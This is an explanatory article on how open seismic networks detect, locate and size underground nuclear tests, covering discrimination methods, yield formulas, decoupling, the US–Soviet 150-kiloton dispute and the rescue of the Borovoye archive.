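# Open Seismic Networks and the Independent Verification of Nuclear Tests

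## How earthquake records reveal a nuclear test

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record the shaking. Governments have used such recordings to monitor one another's weapons tests since the 1950s. Recordings from many seismic stations are now public, so scientists outside government can also check whether a test took place, where it was and how large it was. Every known nuclear test since 1980 has been underground, and the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) judges seismology to be the most effective technology for monitoring underground tests.

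The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that prepares the treaty's verification, runs a worldwide network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), and gives the data mainly to governments. Universities and earthquake agencies run thousands of other stations. About 150 of these make up the Global Seismographic Network (GSN). Its recordings are open data, so anyone can download them without belonging to a government or signing a confidentiality agreement.

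Seismic data come in two forms. Waveform data are the continuous record of ground motion at a station. Analysts use waveform data to compile a bulletin, which lists seismic events with the time, place and magnitude of each.

### From the blast to the recording

Seismologists express an explosion's energy, called its yield, in tons or kilotons of TNT. A kiloton is 4.2 × 10¹² joules. When a device explodes deep in solid rock, much of this energy melts and deforms the rock nearby, and some travels outward as elastic waves.

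P (primary) waves arrive first, pushing and pulling the rock along their direction of travel. S (secondary) waves shake the rock at right angles to their path and move at about 60 per cent of the speed of P waves. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface, and at long distances each cycle takes about 20 seconds to pass.

An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction at once, which makes strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and this shearing makes strong S waves and surface waves. Most methods of telling the two apart rely on this difference, although real explosions produce S waves too. *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009) reviews several possible causes of these S waves, including cracking of the rock and scattering near the surface, and concludes that the physical cause is still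 poorly understood. Identification therefore relies more on comparison with past explosions than on theory.

Seismologists call signals recorded more than about 1,600 kilometres from their source teleseismic. These signals pass through the Earth's deep interior and weaken little between roughly 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres, so stations outside a large country can monitor all of it. Regional signals, recorded closer in, travel through the crust and the top of the mantle. They are stronger and keep their high frequencies, but uneven rock distorts them. For an explosion below a kiloton, the teleseismic signal may be too weak to use, and monitoring then depends on stations within regional range.

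### Detecting and locating an event

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) describes the fixed order in which analysts work. They detect signals at each station, group the signals that share a source, estimate where and when the event happened, and then try to identify it as an explosion, an earthquake or something else. They estimate an explosion's yield separately, and that estimate can be uncertain by a factor of three even when nobody doubts that the event was an explosion.

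Detection is mostly automatic. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how software at the treaty's data centre in Vienna compares the average amplitude in a short time window with the average in a long one and declares an arrival when the ratio passes a set value. Because this method requires no prior knowledge of the signal's shape, it also picks up many unwanted signals, and a good station may register hundreds of detections a day. Grouping these detections into events is hard. At the prototype of the Vienna centre, 40 per cent or more of a day's detections matched no listed event, typically because the source was too small for three stations to detect.

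To locate an event, seismologists use arrival times. The P wave reaches station *i* at

tᵢ = t₀ + T(dᵢ, h)

where t₀ is the moment of the event and T is the travel time that a model of the Earth predicts for a distance dᵢ and a source depth h. Latitude, longitude, depth and t₀ are all unknown. A program starts from a guess, compares the predicted arrivals with the observed ones, and shifts the guess until the mismatch is as small as possible.

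A single station gives far less information about an event's location than several do. S waves travel more slowly than P waves, so the lag between their arrivals indicates the distance to the event. If P waves travel 8 kilometres a second and S waves 4.8, each second of lag corresponds to 12 kilometres. A one-minute lag therefore puts the event about 720 kilometres away, somewhere on a circle around the station. A seismometer that records motion in three directions adds a rough bearing. The depth remains unknown, and there is no second station to reveal an error.

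Locating a seismic event with a stated margin of error usually requires at least three stations. Estimates of its size are also less reliable when few stations are available. Bowers and Selby cite a case in which P-wave amplitudes varied by a factor of 20 across a network in Kyrgyzstan. Each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold change in amplitude, so that spread amounts to 1.3 units, and an estimate from a single station would have depended heavily on which station was used.

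More stations reduce the error in an event's estimated location but do not eliminate it, because seismic waves travel at different speeds through different rock and no model captures all of the variation. Monitoring specialists aim for a 90 per cent confidence area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, equal to a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres, because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to that area.

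### Arrays and the detection threshold

The ground is always moving slightly, and this background noise can hide a weak signal. The usual remedy is a seismic array, a group of sensors spread over a few kilometres. *On exploitation of small-aperture NORESS type arrays for enhanced P-wave detectability* (1988), a paper from the Norwegian institute NORSAR, gives the principle that a P wave looks nearly the same at every sensor, while the noise does not. Suppose each of *n* sensors records a signal of amplitude *s* and independent noise of typical size σ. An analyst shifts the recordings so that the P waves line up, then adds them. The signals add to *ns*, but the noise partly cancels and grows only to √*n* · σ. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises from *s*/σ to √*n* · *s*/σ.

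Sixteen sensors should thus improve the ratio fourfold, which lowers the smallest detectable event by 0.6 magnitude units. The time shifts that line up the signals also show the direction the wave came from. Kitov notes that the gain is lower in practice. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes the large array that Norway built between 1968 and 1970 under an agreement with the United States. It had 22 clusters of six short-period sensors across 110 kilometres. In theory, its 132 sensors yield a gain of more than 11, but P-wave amplitudes can differ by up to a factor of eight across the array. NORSAR's later array, NORESS, opened in 1985. It was much smaller, was used to detect high-frequency regional signals, and became the model for arrays in other countries.

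The square-root rule also assumes that the noise is random. *Seismic noise suppression* (Kitov, 2026) describes how this assumption fails after a very large earthquake, when the noise consists of waves much like the ones analysts are looking for. For several minutes, the treaty's network is effectively unable to detect signals from a test over an area that can stretch for thousands of kilometres.

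A network's detection threshold is the smallest event it can reliably detect in a given region. By the National Research Council's convention, this means a 90 per cent chance that enough stations will detect the event to locate it. Specialists usually state the threshold as a body-wave magnitude (mb), measured from P waves. The Council put it at about mb 3.8 for worldwide teleseismic monitoring and mb 2.8 where regional stations are available. For an explosion in firm contact with hard rock, these magnitudes correspond to yields of roughly 200 and 20 tons.

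These figures are averages over time. On 9 February 1998, four Nordic arrays together could have detected an event of about magnitude 1.8 at Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic. The National Research Council reports that this threshold rose to 3.1 for about ten minutes when waves from an earthquake in the Sea of Okhotsk passed through.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Networks with lower detection thresholds record more earthquakes. Somewhat more than 7,000 a year reach magnitude 4, and about 60,000 reach magnitude 3. Seismologists have several ways to distinguish earthquakes from explosions, but all these methods are less effective for smaller events.

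An event that is certainly deeper than 10 kilometres is natural, because nobody can bury a bomb that far down. But depth is hard to establish, because a shallow event and a deeper one that occurs a second or two later can produce almost the same P-wave arrival times at distant stations. Analysts therefore look for depth phases, waves that first travel upward, bounce off the surface and arrive just behind the direct P wave. These are faint in small events, and below about magnitude 4.5 analysts depend heavily on arrays to find them. When the Vienna centre tried automatic screening, depth alone ruled out only about 15 per cent of events.

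A shallow earthquake produces surface waves six to eight times larger than those of an explosion with equally strong P waves. Seismologists therefore compare mb, the magnitude they measure from P waves, with Ms, the magnitude they measure from surface waves. Ms is 0.8 to 0.9 units higher for an earthquake than for an explosion of the same mb. This comparison works well for large events, but much below magnitude 4 the surface waves are usually too weak to measure at a distance. According to Bowers and Selby, both observation and modelling also suggest that the values for earthquakes and explosions may converge at around mb 4.5 and below, although other researchers studying Nevada found the reverse.

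**First motion and moment tensor.** An explosion pushes the ground outward on every side, so the first movement at every station should be upward. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Near Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, 7 of 20 events in one study began with a clear downward movement at the Urumqi station about 250 kilometres away, which identified them as earthquakes. This would not have shown up at distant stations, where waves from earthquakes in that area typically also start upward. Seismologists can describe the forces at the source more fully with a moment tensor, which they obtain by fitting the long-period part of the seismogram. Routine worldwide solutions cover events down to about magnitude 5. Special studies have reached 4.0 near Lop Nor and 3.3 in Nevada, but in smaller events noise hides the long-period waves.

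Amplitudes at regional distances fluctuate too much for any magnitude scale to reliably separate explosions from earthquakes, according to *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017), a study of the North Korean tests. Analysts instead use the P/S ratio, which is the strength of the P waves divided by that of the S waves in a high-frequency band, often 6 to 8 cycles a second. They correct the ratio for the path the waves took and compare it with those of earlier events in the same area. Six explosions at Lop Nor had consistently higher ratios than most of 27 nearby earthquakes.

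The P/S ratio works on smaller events than the other methods, and one good station may be enough to apply it. It has three weaknesses. First, rock in parts of the Middle East absorbs S waves more strongly than P waves, which can make an earthquake look like an explosion unless analysts have calibrated the region. Second, Bowers and Selby discuss a hypothesis that for smaller explosions, the contrast with earthquakes appears only at higher frequencies. If that is right, identifying a small test would require a nearby station, because high frequencies fade fastest. Third, the known explosions come from a handful of test sites where nobody was trying to hide them, so a secret test elsewhere might not resemble them.

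Seismologists prefer to combine several methods. The teleseismic signals from a magnitude 4.3 event near Lop Nor on 13 March 2003 looked ambiguous, but depth phases, the P/S ratio, a downward first motion at Urumqi, the moment tensor and some comparisons of surface and body waves all pointed to an earthquake.

### Matching a new signal against an old one

Two events at nearly the same spot send their waves along nearly the same path, and their seismograms look alike even when one event is far larger than the other. Waveform cross-correlation exploits this. An analyst takes the recording of a known event as a template *s* and slides it along the continuous record *x*, computing at each time *t*

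C(t) = Σ x(t+k) s(k) / √( Σ x(t+k)² · Σ s(k)² )

where the sums run over all samples *k* of the template. C is 1 when the two shapes are identical, whatever their size, and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. A peak in C that stands out from its surroundings marks a probable event near the old one. At regional range "near" means within several kilometres. The method can find a signal with a tenth of the amplitude of the noise if the noise is random, and Kitov puts the reduction in detection threshold at an order of magnitude.

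Correlation detection needs a template, so it works best at places with earlier recorded events. It works less well when other events overlap. In 2012 the National Research Council concluded that earthquakes could not effectively mask explosions. To test this, Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory scaled down real explosion recordings from Nevada, inserted them into earthquake records and searched for them with correlation detectors (*Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, 2025). The detectors found a 1.7-ton explosion 97 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions. The rate fell to 37 per cent when an earthquake happened within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). This weakens the 2012 conclusion for very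 small explosions but is less informative about larger ones. A tester who wanted to use the effect would also have to fire within moments of an earthquake, without being able to schedule it.

### From magnitude to yield

The relation between magnitude and yield has the form

mb = a + b log₁₀(Y)

with Y in kilotons. Seismologists fitted the constants to past tests of known yield. The value of *a* depends mainly on how well the rock beneath a region transmits P waves. The value of *b* is about 0.75 for explosions above a kiloton, less than 1 because testers buried larger devices deeper, where they convert less of their energy into seismic waves. For very small explosions, which a tester would probably bury deeper than their size requires, the National Research Council uses *b* = 1.

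North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1. The Council groups North Korea with eastern Kazakhstan as a region of efficient transmission, so *a* = 4.45 is the natural choice. Then log₁₀(Y) = (4.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −0.47, and Y is about 0.34 kilotons. Other published constants give other answers for the same magnitude:

| Calibration | a | b | Yield at mb 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Kazakhstan, Lop Nor | 4.45 | 0.75 | 0.34 kt |
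| The same, with the slope for small explosions | 4.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 kt |
| Novaya Zemlya | 4.30 | 0.75 | 0.54 kt |
| Nevada | 4.05 | 0.75 | 1.17 kt |

An error of 0.1 in the magnitude could put the first figure anywhere between 0.25 and 0.46 kilotons, so "a few hundred tons" is about as precise as the estimate can be. US intelligence said only that the yield was less than a kiloton. The choice of formula matters more at lower magnitudes. The National Academy of Sciences calculated that mb 2.75 corresponds to 5 tons under one relation for hard rock and 22 tons under another. An explosion in soft rock can need ten or more times the yield of one in hard rock to produce the same magnitude.

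### What seismology cannot show

A single chemical charge and a nuclear device of the same yield produce the same seismic signal if both are deep enough to contain the blast. Proving that an explosion was nuclear therefore requires other evidence, above all radioactive gases or particles that leak out of the ground. A magnitude of 4 or more is still a strong hint, because at most a few chemical explosions a year are that large. A few hundred a year are around magnitude 3, most of them mine blasts. Miners usually fire many small charges in sequence, which spreads the signal out and often allows seismologists to recognise a mine blast.

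A quiet record puts an upper limit on the yield of any test but does not prove that none took place. A tester can raise that limit by decoupling, or exploding the device inside a large underground cavity. Most of the energy then goes into compressing the gas in the cavity, and the seismic waves are weaker by an amount called the decoupling factor. According to the National Research Council, the factor was about 70 in the American Sterling test of 1966, a 380-ton explosion in a salt cavity. At that factor, a 1-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 15 tons.

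In a larger Soviet test at Azgir in 1976, of 8 to 10 kilotons, the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of only 12 to 15 because it was too small for the yield. Kitov writes that the cavity hid this explosion from stations outside the Soviet Union, which is hard to reconcile with the Council's account that stations as far away as Canada recorded it at magnitude 4.06.

### Why a bulletin is not enough

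An outsider who relies on a bulletin sees only the events its compilers chose to keep. At the Vienna centre, software turns detections into tentative events, which analysts refine into a daily list of typically more than 100 (Auer and Prior, 2014, *A new era of nuclear test verification*). The list excludes events that do not meet the centre's criteria. Kitov counted the listed events around Lop Nor at each magnitude and found that the counts fall short of the expected trend below about mb 4.0. The recordings also contain unlisted events that do meet the criteria. In earlier trials, analysts who reviewed candidates from cross-correlation added 50 to 70 per cent more qualifying events to the list. Compilers of earthquake catalogues deliberately leave out most mine blasts because they are concerned with earthquake hazard.

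Bulletins also contain mistakes that analysts can find only by checking the waveforms. After India's test of 11 May 1998, the bulletin of the US National Earthquake Information Center attributed surface waves from a different event to the explosion, and some authors relied on them. Bulletins seldom contain enough information to identify an explosion, because P/S ratios, first motions and cross-correlation all require the recorded ground motion. Estimating how large an explosion could have been without leaving a visible signal requires it too.

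Old seismic recordings can reveal tests that were missed at the time. Western seismologists had documented most of the 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan, from distant (teleseismic) recordings. After the Soviet Union broke up, archives of regional recordings from Central Asia opened, and researchers found another 26 nuclear explosions in them, most below a kiloton, that nobody had recognised from the distant recordings.

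## The academic seismic networks and how their data became public

The United States built the first worldwide network of identical seismic stations to monitor nuclear tests, and let anyone buy copies of the recordings. In the late 1950s it was discussing a test ban with the Soviet Union and Britain. American officials would not agree to ban explosions they could not detect, and seismologists could not yet reliably identify small underground ones. In 1959 a government panel recommended improving the country's seismology. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, then paid the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian body, to design and install what became the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN).

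### A military network with public films

The first station of the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) opened near Albuquerque, New Mexico, in October 1961. By the end of 1967 there were 117, most of them outside the United States. Many countries already had seismic observatories, but their instruments differed, so a wave could look larger at one station than at another because of the equipment alone. Every WWSSN station had the same six seismographs, three for short-period waves and three for long-period ones, and a crystal clock that radio signals kept on time. To calibrate a seismograph, technicians passed a known electric current through it and measured how far the trace moved. *World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network* (Peterson and Hutt, 2014) describes the procedure and gives the equations for calculating ground motion from a trace.

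The stations recorded on photographic drums. Staff developed the records on site and sent them to a data centre, which copied them onto 70-millimetre and 35-millimetre film and, after 1978, onto microfiche. Anyone could order copies from the centre at a nominal price. A World Data Center in Colorado also held the seismograms from 1961 onwards and admitted visitors during working hours, according to a listing at UKSSDC, a British data centre. Seismologists used the films to work out how faults slip in earthquakes and to help develop the theory of plate tectonics, so universities soon had their own reasons to want such a network.

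The network had no stations in the Soviet bloc, China or France, so Western seismologists had to study Soviet tests from a distance. *The Borovoye Geophysical Observatory, Kazakhstan*, by Richards, Kim and Ekström, reports that until the late 1980s it was a crime in the Soviet Union to let seismograms of Soviet nuclear explosions leave the country.

DARPA stopped funding the network in 1967, soon after it was completed, and Congress could not agree on moving the cost to the Commerce Department, so routine maintenance and training lapsed. The US Geological Survey (USGS) took the network over in the early 1970s and ran it at a reduced level until 1996.

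### IRIS, GEOSCOPE and the federation

Digital recording began to replace film in the 1970s. The first American digital stations missed many of the slowest ground motions, and atmospheric disturbances affected their instruments (Ringler, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Albuquerque Seismological Laboratory Strategic Vision*). France started its own worldwide network, GEOSCOPE, in 1982, with broadband seismometers that recorded motion in three directions.

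In October 1984 a group of US universities founded IRIS, the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology. Two months later IRIS published a science plan for a new global network, which became the GSN. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the USGS shared the work. They started with the existing digital stations and a small network run by the University of California, San Diego. The Seismological Society of America's *Global Seismology* dates the GSN's introduction to 1988 and describes it as part of a larger IRIS proposal that also included a public archive and a shared pool of instruments. IRIS merged with another research consortium in 2023 to form the EarthScope Consortium, which now runs the archive.

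Networks in different countries exchange recordings through the International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks (FDSN). Its "backbone" stations send their data to the IRIS archive for distribution. According to an overview published by Tudor Rose, networks worldwide exchange tens of terabytes a year. Participation is uneven because many national earthquake agencies share only as much as their budgets and equipment allow. Global coverage is also uneven.

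### From the sensor to the download

At a GSN station, a very broadband seismometer records ground motion ranging from the slow tides of the solid Earth to the rapid shaking of a nearby earthquake. Installers often put the sensor in a borehole to shield it from wind and temperature changes. A digitiser converts the sensor's output into whole numbers, called counts, and timestamps them. The station sends the counts to a data centre over a satellite or internet link in near real time.

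Older stations could not keep or send everything they measured. In 1986 American scientists designed a data system for three stations in Kazakhstan. It reduced about 6 kilobytes of data a second to an average of 75 to 225 bytes, mainly by saving the full detail only when the software detected an event. A modern archive keeps the continuous record, so analysts can search it years later for signals that nobody noticed at the time.

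The archive stores recordings from many networks in a common format. IRIS's *SEED Manual V2.4* describes the problems the SEED format was meant to solve: institutions distributed data in their own formats, which took recipients substantial work to read, and the supporting information was sometimes incomplete or existed only on paper. Anyone can now download GSN recordings for free.

A seismic recording is hard to interpret without the station metadata, which includes the sensor's position, orientation, timing and sensitivity. On 17 October 1978 the Soviet Union set off a 22-kiloton explosion as part of its programme of industrial nuclear blasts. At Borovoye, a secret observatory in northern Kazakhstan about 1,200 kilometres away, the recording peaked at 842 counts. An analyst could not compute a magnitude from that number without knowing the instrument's sensitivity, which was about 1,268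 counts for each micrometre of ground movement. The ground there therefore moved by about two-thirds of a micrometre. *Borovoye Digital Seismogram Archive for Underground Nuclear Tests During 1966–1996* (Kim, Richards and colleagues, 2001) gives both the peak count and the sensitivity.

### Calibration and redundancy

If the sensitivity stated in a station's metadata is wrong by a factor of two, the magnitude is off by 0.3 units, and with the usual slope of 0.75 the yield is off by a factor of about 2.5. The Albuquerque laboratory, which runs the USGS part of the GSN, therefore checks its stations. Visiting staff set up independent equipment to verify a sensor's sensitivity, orientation and location. Analysts compare the seismometer with a second type of sensor at the same station, and after earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more they compare the recordings with computed seismograms. The laboratory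 sends its quality measurements to EarthScope, which passes them on to users.

Even after standard corrections, magnitudes from individual stations scatter by 0.20 to 0.25 units around the average. If the errors are independent, the square-root rule for arrays applies here too, and averaging 25 stations reduces an error of 0.25 to 0.05. Having many stations also lets a sceptic leave out any that look suspicious and see whether the answer changes, or repeat the calculation with stations run by a different country. Someone who falsified one station's recording would have to explain why it disagreed with those from neighbouring stations.

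Anyone can download the recordings, convert the counts into ground motion and repeat a published measurement without asking its author for anything. This checks the measurement but not necessarily its interpretation. Averaging more stations does not remove an error that affects all of them in the same direction, such as the one in the US government's 1970s and 1980s estimates of Soviet yields.

### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

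In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990, but both governments said they had observed the limit since 1976. Explosions this large are easy to detect anywhere in the world, so the argument was only about their size.

The upper mantle beneath the American test site in Nevada is hot and absorbs much more P-wave energy than the rock beneath the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Nevada's magnitude-yield curve therefore overestimates the yields of tests in Kazakhstan. The United States had seen this effect in Alaska. The 1965 Longshot explosion there had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*.

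The remedy is to subtract a correction *B* from the magnitude before using the formula. With the Nevada curve that Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, use for large explosions, the yield *Y* in kilotons is given by

log₁₀(Y) = 1.25 (mb − B) − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached about mb 6.2. The yield this implies depends heavily on the correction:

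| Correction B | Basis | Yield at mb 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada curve applied directly | 631 kt |
| 0.20 | US government value from 1977 | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | Estimate from the frequency content of the signals | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | Surface waves and P-wave travel times | 173 kt |

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which monitors foreign tests for the US government, began reporting Soviet yields well over the limit in 1976. The next year, its scientific panel agreed that a correction was needed but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests close to the limit looked like violations, and from 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

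Seismologists outside the monitoring agency could test the correction because much of the data they needed was public. The government kept the constants in its formula secret, but it had published the yields of many Nevada explosions, and open stations around the world had recorded the Soviet ones. Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes of Columbia University estimated Soviet yields from surface waves in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984). Hot rock in the upper mantle has little effect on surface waves with a 20-second period, so the relation between surface-wave magnitude (Ms) and yield is nearly the same for hard rock everywhere. Evernden, a geophysicist at the USGS, and Marsh, a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, took the magnitudes of 33 Soviet explosions from Sykes and Cifuentes and calculated each yield twice, once from P waves and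 once from surface waves. The P-wave curve for Nevada gave yields three to four times larger than the surface waves did. The two sets agreed best with a correction of 0.35 for the Soviet site at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

One objection was that a large explosion can release strain already stored in the surrounding rock, which produces additional surface waves. Sykes and Cifuentes had calibrated their curve using only explosions in which this effect was small or negligible. A second method did not use surface waves. Hot rock both slows and weakens P waves, so late arrivals at a station indicate how much energy the rock beneath it absorbs. Soviet seismologists had published P-wave arrival times from a station at Semipalatinsk for decades. Evernden used these times to calculate a correction of 0.45, with a stated error of 0.02.

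This was strong evidence against violations of several hundred kilotons, but weaker evidence that every Soviet test had stayed within the limit. Evernden and Marsh still estimated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons for the five largest explosions at Semipalatinsk, averaging about 175. They acknowledged that these tests might have been slightly too large, but a slightly larger correction would also explain the figures. With *B* at 0.50, the formula gives 150 kilotons for mb 6.2. Van der Vink and Paine report that all the Soviet tests fell within the 90 per cent range expected from measurement error if none had exceeded the limit. The two governments had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

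Officials also argued that the Soviet Union could test at 300 kilotons undetected because seismic estimates were accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. But a 300-kiloton explosion would have had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or below, and the same chance of measuring more than 600, and a government planning to cheat could not control which error occurred.

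The uncertainty was also reducible. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, combining them gives

F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining two independent methods of estimating a test's yield, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Another useful method uses Lg waves, which travel long distances through continental crust but fade quickly under an ocean. To use them well, seismologists needed stations inside the Soviet Union.

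### American stations in the Soviet Union

The American and Soviet governments had come close to installing a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1979, when American negotiators proposed it and the Soviet side accepted. The United States then withdrew the offer because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

Seven years later, in May 1986, a private group succeeded. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for three stations around Semipalatinsk and three around the Nevada site. American researchers had the first Soviet station running on 9 July. Private foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, supplied most of the American money, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues,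 1987). The teams drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite and followed the specifications IRIS had drawn up for its new global network. In September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity.

In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the USGS install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, but the Reagan White House rejected the plan. That year a Defense Department official told the Senate that seismologists had no hard data on which to base their estimates of Soviet yields.

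IRIS saw that the Soviet Union would now accept foreign stations and negotiated a permanent arrangement. In April 1988, IRIS and the USGS began the Joint Seismic Program with the Soviet Academy. By 1993, eleven stations were operating in the former Soviet Union, including one at Obninsk, and a similar number in the United States were sending data to Russia.

### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan preferred a different way of measuring yields, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the explosive. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments measure how quickly it shortens. Analysts estimate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. The method requires the testing country's cooperation, so it cannot detect a secret test. It is also sensitive to small errors in the distance between cable and explosive.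 At a depth of 700 metres, an error of one metre changes the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons.

The two governments agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which they would compare methods on one explosion in each country. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists present. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150, while distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140. The American ambassador to the testing talks said that the true yield was clearly below 150. CORRTEX had a stated uncertainty of 30 per cent, so its reading did not contradict the ambassador's statement. However, the administration had accused the Soviet Union on the basis of estimates that were also uncertain.

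The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House said that day that the experiments had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Sykes and Ekström, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined surface waves and body waves, applied the calibration that academics had derived before the experiment, and estimated the yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Their uncertainty factor was 1.28 at the 68 per cent level, or a range of about 88 to 145 kilotons. The result was direct evidence that the academic calibration for Kazakhstan was sound, though one explosion could not prove that every earlier test was legal.

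Outsiders would have learned more if they had seen all the yields. The Soviet government gave the United States the yields of five past tests and, according to van der Vink and Paine, was willing to let it publish them along with the yield of the joint experiment. The US government refused, and a lawsuit to obtain them failed. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many other explosions. A Norwegian seismic array had measured Lg waves from four of these, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published ones, the accuracy that the administration attributed to CORRTEX.

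Van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council. Both organisations had a stake in the dispute, which is a reason for caution about their claim that officials used verification to delay a full test ban. Their technical conclusion has independent support. They quote *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress in which the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that on-site methods like CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic ones. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" from its annual report on Soviet compliance, though it still wrote that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

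### The Borovoye archive

The Soviet Union had kept its own recordings of all these explosions. At the IRIS workshop of spring 1990, Soviet seismologists told Western colleagues about the observatory at Borovoye, which had been recording digitally since 1966. It lay about 700 kilometres from Semipalatinsk, and signals from Nevada, some 10,000 kilometres away, arrived there two to three times stronger than expected from global averages. Richards and Ekström visited in 1991 and found an archive on thousands of deteriorating magnetic tapes, in a 17-track format that only one Russian-made machine could read.

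*A digital seismogram archive of nuclear explosion signals* (An, Ovtchinnikov and colleagues, 2015) describes how seismologists from Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States rescued the archive, copying about 8,000 tapes of roughly 10 megabytes each. The work took more than 20 years and hundreds of person-years. IRIS paid for the early work, and an international science centre in Moscow and the US Air Force provided later funding.

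The first public release, in April 2001, covered 711 underground nuclear tests:

| Tests by | Number in the archive |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, at Semipalatinsk | 228 |
| Soviet Union, at Novaya Zemlya | 31 |
| Soviet Union, industrial explosions | 80 |
| United States | 278 |
| United Kingdom, in Nevada | 15 |
| France, in the Pacific | 68 |
| China, at Lop Nor | 11 |

This release contained many glitches and often lacked the instruments' responses. Researchers could use it to measure arrival times and compare different waves in the same recording, but they could not always convert the signals into true ground motion. A second release corrected these problems in more than 3,700 recordings of almost 500 explosions in Europe and Asia. Most modern stations opened too late to record many nuclear tests, so seismologists rely on archives like this one to develop and check methods of telling small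 explosions from earthquakes.

Some of Borovoye's recordings could also show whether an ambiguous event was an earthquake or an explosion. An event near the Semipalatinsk test site on 20 March 1976 produced an upward first movement at every distant station, as an explosion would. At Borovoye, about 600 kilometres away, the first movement was downward, which identified the event as an earthquake. Richards and colleagues write that only data like Borovoye's could have shown this from first motions. Outsiders did not see the recording until about 15 years later.

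### The open networks in 2026

EarthScope's *Global Seismographic Network* puts the GSN at about 150 stations, while *ANSS Seminar 5/21*, a USGS seminar notice (Barnhart, 2026), gives about 140. The difference probably comes from stations that meet the network's standards but receive no money from the NSF or the USGS. An earlier EarthScope breakdown listed 99 USGS stations, 40 NSF-funded stations operated by the University of California, San Diego, and 13 affiliates. EarthScope took over the San Diego stations in September 2024. Nearly 30 GSN stations also send data directly to the treaty's data centre in Vienna.

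The NSF and the USGS are still the main funders. *The Global Seismograph Network* (Busby, Aderhold and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US Departments of Energy and State have also contributed. In its annual report, EarthScope (2025) announced a five-year agreement worth more than $200 million, which also covers portable instruments, satellite positioning networks and data services. The network is therefore independent of the test-ban treaty but not of the US government. Its users include the Air Force Technical Applications Center, whose yield estimates academics disputed in the 1980s.

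Ringler and colleagues list equipment due for replacement, including sensors that an existing upgrade project has not yet reached and digitisers for which the laboratory must still choose and test a successor. They also calculated how background noise at the stations the USGS uses to measure earthquakes affects the smallest event it can measure, counting an event as measurable if at least ten stations record a clear P wave. The smallest measurable events would be between about mb 2.4 and 3.0, depending on the region, if every station were as quiet as the quietest places on Earth, and between about 4.8 and 5.4 if every station were as noisy as the noisiest.

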